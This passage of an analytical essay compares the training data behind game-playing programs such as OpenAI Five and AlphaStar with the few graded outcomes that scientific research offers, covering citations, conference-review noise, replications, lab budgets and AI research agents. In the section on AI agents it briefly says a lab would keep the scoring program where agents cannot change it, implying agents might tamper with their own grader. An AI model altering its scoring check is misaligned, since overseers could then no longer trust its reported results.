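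Hilton and colleagues assume that time steps are independent and that useful feedback is always available, and neither is true of a strategy game. The second assumption failed in Straka and colleagues' later work on Generals.io. When they trained on the full-size map, a network that moved at random almost never captured the enemy's base, so it had almost no wins to learn from. The chance of winning by accident falls much faster than linearly as the distance to the base grows. Guessing one particular route by choosing among four directions at each step would take 256 attempts on average for a four-step route and 17 billion for a 17-step route. A real game offers many routes, so the odds are better, but they still fall steeply with distance.

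The solution was to start with a short game and gradually lengthen it. The two bases started two to six cells apart, and the distance grew in five stages to between 17 and 28. The agent advanced a stage whenever it won at least 60 per cent of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. Such a curriculum avoids much of the difficulty of a long horizon, but it only works for games that can be shortened.

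The same limitation matters for a forecast Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She assumed that the data a system needs grows in proportion to an "effective horizon length", which includes how late, rare and noisy the rewards are. Hilton and colleagues' result supports proportional growth only for how late rewards come, and only once the fixed term a is small compared with the part that grows. They say it is unclear whether any realistic task has reached that point.

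They also compared their networks with people. In one-against-one Dota 2, they estimate that a human would need 50 to 500 hours to match what an extremely large network would learn from 5 billion time steps, and conclude that people are 100 to 1,000 times as efficient. That range fits 30 time steps per second of play. At OpenAI Five's rate of 7.5 steps per second, 5 billion time steps would be 185,000 hours, and the ratio would be 370 to 3,700. Both ranges leave out the years people have already spent learning to see, plan and compete.

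### What theory adds

Mathematicians have also studied how many games a learner needs when information is hidden. Their unit is the information set, a group of situations that a player can't tell apart because she has seen and done the same things in each. The two poker hands used earlier to explain regret belong to the same information set.

Bai, Jin, Mei and Yu proved in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) that, in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a learner can come within ε of a Nash equilibrium after about

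(XA + YB) ÷ ε²

games. X and Y are the numbers of information sets for the two players, A and B the numbers of actions they can choose from, and ε the most that either player could still gain by changing strategy. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and powers of the number of moves in a game. Apart from those, no method can do better in the worst case.

The formula contains 1 ÷ ε² because halving a margin of error takes four times as many trials, as in the poker matches. The learner has to try every action in every information set about that many times, which gives the factor XA + YB. If each player has 1,000 information sets with three actions in each, and the tolerance is one per cent of the stakes, the formula gives 6,000 ÷ 0.0001 = 60 million games.

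The effects of hidden information and game length are hard to separate. In chess, a program can ignore how a position came about and learn one value for it, so thousands of different games contribute to the same estimate. In poker or Stratego the history matters, because an opponent's earlier choices are evidence about her hidden cards or pieces. If each decision can lead to ten distinguishable developments, four decisions give 10⁴ histories and eight give 10⁸, so doubling the length squares the number of histories. Extra length therefore adds much more to the training needed when the history matters, at least for a learner that treats every history as a separate problem.

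No strong program learns that way, since even no-limit poker has far too many decision points. Pluribus groups similar hands, and the neural networks of OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Ataraxos apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. The bound is therefore far too high for these programs. How much play they needed depended mainly on how well they generalised, which the formula doesn't measure.

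A simulator can also provide information during training that a player wouldn't have. AlphaStar's value function received data on the opponent's units as well as its own, while the policy that chose the actions received only what a player would see. This gives the policy much clearer feedback on its actions. Vinyals and colleagues tested the method by training agents to beat a fixed set of opponents. Agents whose value function had the opponent's information won 82 per cent of their games, compared with 22 per cent for agents without it. Berner and colleagues hadn't used this method for Dota 2 but consider it promising for that game.

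### Intermediate rewards and the wait for feedback

OpenAI and DeepMind dealt with long games in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI rewarded its program throughout each game. Each hero earned 0.006 for every unit of gold, lost 1 for dying and gained or lost up to 2 as its health changed. The team earned 5 for winning and up to 5 more for damaging the enemy's main building, whose destruction ends the game. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned the team 6. Killing one of the weak units that wander the map was worth about 0.4 in all, so killing a dozen early in the game earned a hero almost as much as winning.

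The program subtracted the enemy team's average from every reward, so one side could gain only at the other's expense. Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on and would otherwise collect most of their reward near the end. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T ÷ 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the start. At 40 minutes, a unit of gold counted for 13 per cent of what it had counted at the beginning.

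The program learned how to play the early part of a game mostly from these intermediate rewards. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a reward 45 minutes away shrinks by a factor of e¹⁵, or about three million, so the prospect of winning had almost no weight at the start of a game. The program could learn only whether its opening moves soon brought gold, experience or safety. With the 360-second horizon that Rerun used later, the factor is about 1,800, and with 840 seconds, the longest horizon that OpenAI Five used, it is only 25.

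OpenAI Five could have learned the early part of the game without this help, though more slowly. In a small experiment, OpenAI rewarded only the final result and set the horizon to an hour. The program reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above the hand-written program's 105, but needed much more play than the version with the full set of rewards. It seemed weaker in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights later in the game, as would be expected if learning from the final result improves late play first. The experiment stopped far below the 254 of the version that beat the world champions, so nobody knows whether rewarding only the final result would have been enough to reach that level.

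AlphaStar's main reward was the final result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. Apart from the occasional rewards for following human strategies, it received no reward during the game, even for gathering resources or destroying buildings. AlphaStar chose how long to wait between actions, so a game took only about 1,600 decisions, within the 1,350 to 2,700 that Rerun's horizon covered. Because it started from human play, its wins and losses were useful to learn from.

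Straka and colleagues compared Generals.io agents given intermediate rewards with agents rewarded only for winning. After 24 hours of training on one processor, the agents with intermediate rewards led by 150 Elo points. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points, and the best of the four agents without intermediate rewards had overtaken two of the four with them. The final agent trained on about ten times as much play and used no intermediate rewards. An earlier program by two of the same researchers had seemed to need them, because without them it became too aggressive and easy to exploit. The most likely explanation is that intermediate rewards help agents learn faster when the amount of training play is small, and matter less as it grows.

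OpenAI also tested how far ahead a skilled program can usefully look. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of three minutes, continued its training with several other horizons of up to 12 minutes, or 5,400 time steps, and measured each version's win rate against the original agent. Win rates rose with longer horizons up to the range of six to 12 minutes, with smaller gains towards the end.

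The test showed that the method could connect an action with rewards thousands of decisions later, which many researchers had doubted was possible without breaking the game into stages. But the agent was already good, and its value function could predict much of what would happen. The test doesn't measure how much a 12-minute horizon would have slowed an agent that was just starting to learn. OpenAI started Rerun at 180 seconds and raised the horizon to 360 only after 20 days. Rerun beat OpenAI Five without going beyond 360 seconds, so the 840 seconds that OpenAI Five ended with turned out to be unnecessary.

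### What prevents a clean separation

An ideal experiment would train one program on short and long versions of a game, each with and without hidden information. The table includes short games with and without hidden information and long games with it, but no long game in which both players see everything. None of these projects also trained its program with the hidden information revealed, so any estimate of what length alone added has to rely on Hilton and colleagues' results with digits.

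The programs also differ in many other ways, including the number of actions available. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and Go about 250, while OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions and AlphaStar among roughly 10²⁶. Having more actions gives a program more ways to go wrong and makes each action rarer in its data. OpenAI Five also had to work out which of its five heroes deserved credit for a success, a problem that a chess program never faces. Its training rewarded each hero mainly for its own results at first and shared the rewards more evenly later.

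The programs also differ in when they used search. AlphaGo Zero searched during training, Ataraxos searched only in actual matches, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar never searched. A program that searches can reach the same strength with less training, as Pluribus did, so its training total understates how much training the game would require without search. Learning from human games similarly lowered AlphaStar's total, because those games replaced an unknown amount of self-play.

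The level of play also varies between rows, even where the last column has the same word. "Superhuman" means better than the best people who play that game. Generals.io has several thousand active players, whereas between half a million and a million people were playing Dota 2 at any one time in the years before OpenAI Five's match, some of them for millions of dollars in prizes. The best players in a much larger and better-paid group are probably closer to the limit of what is possible, so reaching their level should take more training even if the two games were equally hard.

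Finally, a published total of simulated games depends on when the team stopped training, and teams stop for many reasons. OpenAI ended Rerun once it had clearly passed OpenAI Five, though it was still improving. AlphaGo Zero trained for weeks after passing the version that beat Lee Sedol, which multiplied its total number of games by six. Sokota and colleagues designed Ataraxos to fit a budget of a few thousand dollars. If DeepMind had stopped after spending that much in 2022, DeepNash would have been much weaker, and Stratego would have looked like a game that self-play couldn't master.

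## Counting the graded outcomes that research offers

Self-play records every choice and its result, but research projects rarely do. A result can train research judgment only if the learner knows which options the researcher had, what she chose or predicted before doing the work, and how it turned out. If the options are missing, the learner can see that something worked but not whether it was better than the alternatives. Checking whether the researcher expected the result also requires a prediction made beforehand.

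### Why a published paper is usually incomplete

Suppose a doctoral student wants a speech-recognition system to make fewer errors in noisy rooms. She has three ideas: changing the network's design, recording more speech in noisy places, and adding artificial noise to the clean recordings she already has. She puts their chances of cutting errors by a tenth at 50, 40 and 20 per cent. She spends two months on the new design, which fails. She then tries the artificial noise, because it takes only a week, and errors fall by 15 per cent. Her paper describes the artificial noise and compares the resulting system with the original.

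Her notebook contains two graded predictions, and both were wrong, since she favoured the idea that failed and doubted the one that worked. The paper reports only the success, so a reader could easily conclude that she expected it to work. She never tried recording more speech, so even the notebook can't show whether that would have worked better.

Public review records also omit most rejected papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers in its main track in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The public records in Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a compilation of review scores, cover 5,275 accepted papers but only 251 rejected ones, because rejected papers appear only if their authors agree. A learner that relied on these records would see 21 acceptances for every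 rejection, although the conference rejected three papers for each one it accepted.

The table lists the main sources of graded outcomes. The figures for a career and a laboratory depend on assumptions set out below.

| Source | Number | Wait for the verdict | Main source of noise | Why outcomes overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's career | 8,000 experiments, 210 projects | Days to years | She grades her own work | Few topics, shared methods |
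| Citations on arXiv | 2.3 million papers | A year or more | Fashion and fame | Papers share topics and authors |
| Conference review | About 20,000 papers per large conference | Four to five months | Committees often disagree | Resubmitted papers, shared reviewers |
| Replications with forecasts | About 100 | A year or more | Small samples | Few fields |
| A laboratory's experiments | 13,000 small choices and 54 large ones a year | Hours to a month | Random variation between runs | Shared code and data |
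| AI agents | Possibly millions of runs a year | Hours | Weak or missing verdicts | Copies of one model |

### One researcher's career

A machine-learning researcher who finished five small experiments a week, 45 weeks a year, for 35 years would complete 35 × 45 × 5 = 7,875 experiments in her career. If she started six projects a year, she would also choose a project 210 times.

She also learns from other people's work. For the 2026 conference of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each (ICLR, 2026). Reviewing for three such conferences a year would add about 440 papers over her career. If she also reads five papers a week and eventually learns how well each held up, that adds another 7,875. The total is about 16,000 outcomes. OpenAI's Rerun finished that many games of Dota 2 roughly every twelve minutes.

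Someone who grows cells or builds instruments might finish one experiment every two weeks, which would cut the number of experiments to a tenth. Publishing more papers wouldn't change the total number of graded outcomes much, because nearly all of them come from small experiments and reading.

The total also combines results that take very different amounts of time to arrive. A small experiment may give its result the next day, while a project may need five years before anyone can tell whether it mattered. With that delay, she would retire before anyone could tell whether her last 30 projects mattered. Her 7,875 experiments average about 38 per project, and experiments in the same project share a dataset, much of the code and often the same mistaken assumption. They can teach her which experiment to run next, but 210 is a better count of the results that can teach her which project to start.

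Few researchers write down their predictions, so most of these outcomes have no recorded prediction to compare them with. A researcher who remembers a surprising failure as something she had half expected will learn less from it than she should.

### Papers and their citations

Citations are by far the largest public source of verdicts. Tong and colleagues' archive lists 2.9 million papers posted on arXiv, the online repository that physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use. The team obtained citation counts for 2.3 million of them, and used papers posted up to the end of 2024 to form the 720,341 pairs mentioned in the first section. Physics supplies 83 per cent of the pairs, and computer science supplies 75,530, or about a tenth.

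Each pair contains two papers from the same subfield and a similar date. The researchers kept a pair only if the two citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30 per cent of the higher count. A paper with 26 citations therefore counts as better than one with 18, but a pair with 27 and 19 is excluded because the difference is just under 30 per cent of 27.

These thresholds reduce the noise but don't remove it. If each citation arrived independently, luck alone would make the difference between 26 and 18 vary by about √(26 + 18) = 6.6. The paper with fewer citations would then have about a one in nine chance of having the higher expected count. Citations actually cluster, because people copy references from one another, so the real chance is probably higher. For their main test, Tong and colleagues used a stricter rule, requiring a difference of at least 32 citations and at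 least half the higher count.

Excluding close pairs also leaves out many of the comparisons researchers would find hardest. A laboratory choosing a project has usually already discarded the obviously poor ideas, and those that remain may differ by less than the threshold.

A graded outcome takes at least several months to arrive. In one test, Tong and colleagues compared papers from 2025 by the citations they had on 22 July 2026, roughly seven to nineteen months after they appeared. They acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first but later become highly influential. A learner trained on early counts would learn to undervalue such papers.

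Citation counts also cover only work that somebody finished and posted, so they can't show what the researchers might have done instead. The nearest substitute in Tong and colleagues' data is a set of 541 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair are linked to the same university researcher, belong to the same subfield and appeared in the same quarter. Comparing them removes some of the advantage that a famous author or institution gives a paper, but it still leaves out the ideas that the researcher rejected.

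### Why a million pairs are not a million outcomes

A set of *n* papers can be paired in n(n − 1) ÷ 2 ways, so 1,415 papers make just over a million pairs. The million labels all come from the same 1,415 citation counts. A good sorting method could put the papers in order with about 13,000 comparisons, and the answers for the other 987,000 pairs would follow from that order. If one paper's count is high only because a celebrity mentioned it, the inflated count affects all 1,414 pairs that include that paper.

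This extreme case doesn't apply to the 720,341 citation pairs, because they come from a much larger pool. At two papers per pair, they contain 1,440,682 entries, but Tong and colleagues warn that this is not a count of distinct papers, because the same paper may appear in several pairs.

Even different papers share causes of success. When a topic becomes fashionable, most papers on it gain citations, including weak ones. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

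n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of outcomes, *m* the number in each group, and ρ the correlation between two outcomes in the same group. Suppose 100,000 papers fall into 1,000 topics of 100 papers each, and the correlation is 0.1. The effective number of outcomes is then 100,000 ÷ 10.9, or about 9,200. The 0.1 is a guess, but even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective number when the groups are large.

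Matching papers by topic and date, as Tong and colleagues do, removes much of this shared effect from each comparison, but not all of it. If one laboratory's papers all do well because its software is easy to use, a learner can count that one advantage as dozens of examples of good judgment.

### Conference reviews

Conferences produce fewer but more deliberate verdicts. A few reviewers read and score each paper, and an area chair, a more senior researcher, recommends a decision.

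| Conference | Papers submitted | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 |

The 2025 figures for ICLR come from a fact sheet by ICLR (2026), and those for CVPR, a computer-vision conference, from the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Together the four conferences received 68,795 submissions, but fewer different papers, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. A second review of the same paper makes the verdict more reliable but doesn't add a new research idea.

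ICLR received 19,525 submissions in 2026 and reached decisions on 13,763. Authors withdrew 5,042, and the organisers rejected 779 without full review for breaking the rules. (These three figures add up to 59 more than the number of submissions.) Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* (2026) gives the withdrawn papers a mean score of 3.36, compared with 3.96 for rejected papers and 5.39 for accepted ones. A learner that uses only the final decisions therefore misses a large share of the poor papers.

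Conference decisions take months. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for papers and 24 September as the date for decisions, a wait of 141 days. Citations take longer, but even the wait for a decision starts long after the researchers have made their important choices.

### How far review committees agree

The best way to measure the noise in these verdicts is to have two committees judge the same papers independently. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, did this with 166 papers. The two committees disagreed on about 26 per cent.

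Most papers are rejected, so two committees would often agree even if both chose at random. With an acceptance rate of 22.5 per cent, random committees would disagree on 2 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 35 per cent of papers. The real committees disagreed only about a quarter less often than that. If they accepted equal numbers, each accepted about 13 per cent of the papers while the other rejected them. Those papers made up about 0.13 ÷ 0.225 = 58 per cent of each committee's acceptances.

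NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them. About half of the list of accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run its review again.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much information a noisy verdict carries. Agreement beyond chance in 2014 was 1 − 0.26 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both committees were judging the same underlying quality and made independent mistakes, each committee's verdicts would have a correlation of √0.26, or about 0.5, with that quality. A learner would then need about 1 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 4 times as many papers to detect a weak pattern in what makes papers good as it would with perfect verdicts. If ICLR's committees were equally noisy in 2026, its 13,763 decisions would carry about as much information as 3,500 perfect ones.

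Cortes and Lawrence later checked the citations of the papers from 2014 and found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citation counts among accepted papers. Part of the reason may be that accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores. Still, a learner trained on reviews could rank work differently from one trained on citations.

Both experiments took place before the conferences grew to their present size. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020, fewer than half as many as in 2025. The chairs' 2025 account describes several sources of noise that came with this growth, including less experienced reviewers and new topics that few reviewers know well. Some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. NeurIPS also rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other people's work.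 Such rejections give a learner misleading feedback because they depend on a co-author's conduct rather than the quality of the research.

ICLR had a worse disruption in 2026. Someone exploited a flaw in its review website and released the identities of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its value before authors replied to the reviews, and new area chairs estimated how each discussion would have ended. ICLR found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. But the final scores don't reflect anything reviewers learned from the authors' replies.

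Scores contain more information than decisions, but they need careful interpretation. According to Paper Copilot, ICLR's accepted papers in 2026 had average scores from 2.5 to 8.5, and its rejected papers from 1.0 to 7.0. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one about 88 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that committees are 88 per cent reliable, because the area chairs saw the scores before deciding. Scores from different years also can't be combined without adjustment. The average submission scored 5.12 in 2025 and 4.21 in 2026, so a score of 5 went from slightly below average to well above it.

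Each paper at ICLR 2026 received about four reviews, if the 76,139 reviews include those of withdrawn papers. Having several reviews helps average out individual opinions, but they all assess the same paper, so counting them as four outcomes would repeat the mistake of counting pairs.

### Replications and forecasts of their results

In a replication project, researchers repeat published experiments to see whether they get the same results. When other researchers forecast the results beforehand, the project provides the fixed question, recorded prediction and later outcome needed to train judgment.

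Replication projects are small. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had originally reported statistically significant results. About 36 per cent of the repeats did. Gordon and colleagues (2021) combined forecasts for 103 replications from four projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the findings replicated. Prediction markets, in which researchers traded bets on each result, were right about 73 per cent of the time, and surveys about 71 per cent.

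With only 103 outcomes, the standard error of the 73 per cent is

√(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 103) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

so these data can't show whether markets are better than surveys. They do show that researchers can predict replications better than chance. Organising a new project often takes a year or more, and a replication can itself fail by chance if its sample is small.

Forecasting a replication also tests only part of research judgment. A finding can replicate and still be too trivial to be worth studying, and someone who can spot false results may still be poor at choosing important questions.

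Rerunning a paper's code takes far fewer resources than repeating its experiment. CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can do this by giving them the code and data behind published papers and checking whether they obtain the reported results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts success at roughly 20 per cent in 2024 and near the maximum fifteen months later. CORE-Bench's 270 tasks come from only 90 papers, each used at three levels of difficulty. A successful run shows that the code produces the published numbers, but not whether the experiment was a good idea, and rejected ideas have no published code to run.

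### What a laboratory could grade in a year

A laboratory can keep the part of the record that papers omit. It can ask researchers to list their options, write down a prediction for each, and run some of the options they would normally reject. The number of graded choices is then

choices = budget ÷ (cost of one run × runs needed per choice)

A hypothetical laboratory spends $20 million a year on computing for experiments. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a graphics processor, it can buy 10 million processor-hours, enough to run about 1,140 processors all year. It spends half the money on short experiments and half on month-long projects.

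| | Short experiment | Month-long project |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 8 | 64 |
| Length of a run | 6 hours | 30 days |
| Processor-hours | 48 | 46,080 |
| Cost of a run | $96 | $92,160 |
| Runs for $10 million | 104,000 | 108 |
| Runs per graded choice | 8 | 2 |
| Graded choices a year | 13,000 | 54 |

Short experiments need several runs because the result varies with random details such as the network's starting values. The formula from the poker section, doubled as before for comparing two options, gives the number of runs for each:

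n = 2 × (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

Suppose repeated runs vary by one percentage point and the better method is two points ahead. The formula gives 3.9, so the laboratory needs four runs of each method, or eight per comparison. If the better method is only one point ahead, the laboratory needs 16 runs of each, and the number of graded choices falls from 13,000 to about 3,300.

For each month-long project, the calculation allows one run of the chosen project and one of a rejected alternative. Because no run is repeated, some of the 54 verdicts will be wrong. Spending the whole $20 million on month-long projects would raise the number of verdicts only to 108. The laboratory could run all of its short experiments in a few weeks if it rented enough processors, but a month-long project takes a month no matter how many others run at the same time. A researcher who waits for each verdict before making the next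 choice gets at most twelve a year.

A month-long project uses about as much computation as 960 short experiments. If each processor runs at 33 per cent of a peak of a quadrillion operations a second, the project uses about 630 petaflop/s-days. That is four times what Rerun's optimisers used to learn from about 87 million games, but the project produces a single final result.

The short experiments have a different weakness. A method that helps a small network trained for six hours may not help a large one trained for months. A researcher would learn from the 13,000 short experiments to predict the results of short experiments very well, but the laboratory also wants to know which results will hold at full scale. To find out, some month-long projects would have to repeat earlier short experiments at a larger scale, and each would use part of the budget for 54 choices.

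Running every rejected option is too expensive for large projects. If each choice has five options, running them all costs about $461,000. A laboratory could instead run its preferred option and give each of the other four a one in ten chance of being run, which would average 1.4 runs and about $129,000 per choice. To estimate how good rejected options generally are, it would count each one it ran ten times, to represent those it skipped. With $10 million, it could cover about 77 choices this way but learn the results of only about 31 rejected options, whereas running everything would cover 21 choices and give results for about 84 rejected options.

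These figures leave out salaries and the time people need to set up experiments. A laboratory with few researchers would probably run out of staff time to set up short experiments before it ran out of money to run them.

### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can relieve the shortage of people to run experiments. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. If that number held steady and each run lasted eight hours, the agents would complete 90,000 runs a day, or 33 million a year. That is slightly more than the 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longer training run.

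An agent's run does not by itself produce a graded research judgment. Many agents do routine programming that involves no research choice. An agent that runs an experiment may record what it did but not the alternatives or how likely it thought each was to succeed. When it finishes, someone still has to decide whether the result is correct and worth having. If the agent decides this itself, it may repeat the error that led it to choose the experiment. Tests can confirm that the code works, but they don't show whether the research question was worth asking.

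In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. But the verdicts came from people who already knew the questions well, so they are more informative than an agent's report that it has finished, though they also take much longer to obtain.

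Expert time would become the limit. If an expert needed five hours to judge each of 33 million runs a year, the work would take 165 million hours, or about 100,000 full-time experts working 1,600 hours each. That is about five times the number of people who reviewed for NeurIPS in 2025. Software already has a similar problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Anthropic's AI model Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint on the company's work.

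The shortage of reviewers matters less when a problem has a reliable numerical score, because a laboratory can then grade an attempt without asking an expert to read it. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with what it calls automated alignment researchers, nine agents that worked on how a weaker AI model could train a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovered. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent in seven days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

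But all 800 hours went into the same problem. Even if the agents finished an experiment every hour, they would have 800 results about how to train a strong model with a weak one, and no evidence about whether another problem deserved the effort more. If any two results on one problem have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, then by the formula for effective sample size, 800 of them are equivalent to about ten independent results for learning about research in general. Adding more agents would hardly change this, because the effective number for a single problem can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is ten here.

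Copies of the same model may also share preferences, and a promising approach that every copy overlooks will go untested however many are running. A laboratory can get more variety by assigning agents different problems and making some of them try ideas they rate as unlikely to work. It would also need to record each agent's prediction before the run starts and keep the scoring program where the agent can't change it.

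## Whether too few outcomes prevents learning research judgment

The argument that research offers too little feedback has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People and models have to learn research judgment as the game programs learned to play, by trial and error from final results.
2. Learning this way takes tens to hundreds of millions of episodes.
3. Research supplies far fewer graded outcomes.
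4. Nobody can therefore learn research judgment this way.

The table shows the size of the shortage as the number of games that three programs played divided by the number of outcomes from each source in research.

| Source of outcomes | Number | Shortfall against AlphaGo Zero (29 million games) | Against Rerun (87 million) | Against OpenAI Five (530 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's month-long projects in a year | 54 | 540,000 times | 1.6 million times | 9.8 million times |
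| Projects in one career | 210 | 140,000 | 410,000 | 2.5 million |
| A laboratory's short experiments in a year | 13,000 | 2,200 | 6,700 | 41,000 |
| All outcomes in one career | 16,000 | 1,800 | 5,400 | 33,000 |
| Papers with citation counts | 2.3 million | 13 | 38 | 230 |

At 54 month-long projects a year, a laboratory would need 1.6 million years to collect one result for each game Rerun played. Citations come much closer to the number of games, though they are noisy and many overlap.

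The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only one way of learning. Showing that nobody can learn research judgment would also require the premise that no other method needs less feedback. Experienced researchers are some evidence against that premise. Traders in prediction markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73 per cent of replications, although none of them had seen millions of graded results.

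OpenAI raised the same difficulty in 2019, when it said that so much experience can be impractical outside games and simulations and called reducing the amount "a next challenge for RL" (reinforcement learning, or training by reward). It got round the problem by training a robot hand in simulation, which works because simulating a hand turning a block costs far less than having a robot practise it. Most research has no such simulator. For example, a laboratory usually has to train a language model to find out whether a new training method improves it.

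### Starting with knowledge

The programs needed tens of millions of games mostly because their networks started with random settings, and OpenAI Five also used each piece of play only about once. AlphaStar is the exception, as it started from human games. The number varied even among programs that started with random settings, and TD-Gammon needed only 1.5 million games.

Before anyone trains a language model to judge research, pretraining has taught it to predict an enormous amount of text, including papers, code and arguments about why experiments failed. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a network that already contains much of what a beginner would have to learn.

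In mathematics, this second stage can need very few examples. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,200 problems, including that one, gave the same score. The average score over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent with the single problem, and to 35.9 per cent with the larger set.

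Two papers from 2026 also report that models can learn from very few examples. *One Sample to Rule Them All* reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's answers in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem built to combine several subjects worked better than any single naturally occurring problem. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* derives a theoretical minimum for the number of examples and reports competitive results with as few as 16.

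However, one example yields many graded outcomes, because the model attempts the same problem repeatedly and every attempt gets a grade. A laboratory can't repeat a two-year project thousands of times to see which approach works, but it can use the project's recorded result to grade any number of predictions about it. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They had the model reason through each pair eight times, so they graded about 5.8 million predictions against 720,341 known results.

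A few examples may only bring out an ability the model already had. Nobody could learn most of the mathematics in MATH500 from one problem, so the small model must have learned much of it beforehand. *The Invisible Leash*, a 2025 paper that Tong and colleagues summarise in an appendix, finds that this kind of training mainly strengthens abilities the pretrained model already has and narrows the range of solutions it tries. Whether a few outcomes would be enough for research judgment therefore depends partly on how much of it pretrained models already have.

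### What models can predict without past results

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured how well five recent models predict results without records of earlier experiments on the task. They took eight old competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and started each with a middling solution. Three of the models proposed changes to these solutions, then wrote and ran the code, which produced 288 ideas, 269 of them usable. All five models then predicted the new score from the current code and score, the idea and the new code.

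The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of change for 82 per cent of ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the real changes, where 0 is useless and 1 is a perfect straight-line fit. Under a simple statistical model, choosing its top-ranked idea gives on average √0.49, or 70 per cent, of the gain from choosing the best idea. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and predicted the direction correctly for 69 per cent of ideas. All five models underestimated large effects. When the real change was two standard deviations, the best model predicted 1.2 on average.

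These figures may overstate how well the models predict results. For half of the cases, the researchers asked for ideas that would worsen the score, to get results in both directions. A researcher usually chooses among ideas that are all supposed to help, which is probably harder. The competitions are also public, and pretraining may have included discussions of what worked in them. The best model's R² varied greatly between tasks, from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for recognising dog breeds.

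TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, tests the same ability in use. A model or a human expert designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate AI agent runs them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models directly for this skill, and that it may be improving as a by-product of general ability. If that is right, a model can design experiments better than experts do without anything like Rerun's 87 million research outcomes.

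The tasks were unusually convenient because every submission got a fast, reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The models also did not have to decide which problem was worth solving. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. The experts were better than the models at judging whether a small improvement was real, because the strongest experts first measured the random variation between runs.

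Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from those runs, given the earlier experiments in the same run. Predicting that each score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed half of the gap between these. So pretrained models have some research judgment, at least for short experiments, with clear room to gain more from outcomes.

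### Adding a few hundred experiments

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave Claude Opus 5 written records of past experiments to read. They didn't change the network. Each record described the starting system, the change someone made and the measured result. The model then ranked changes it hadn't seen. The table compares its rankings with the true order, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The last column is for ridge regression, a standard statistical method that the researchers fitted to the same records.

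| What the experiments tried to improve | Records | Model without records | Model with records | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing, through reinforcement learning | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Mathematics, through learning from another model | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| The speed of a language model in use | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
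| A language model of the diffusion type | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

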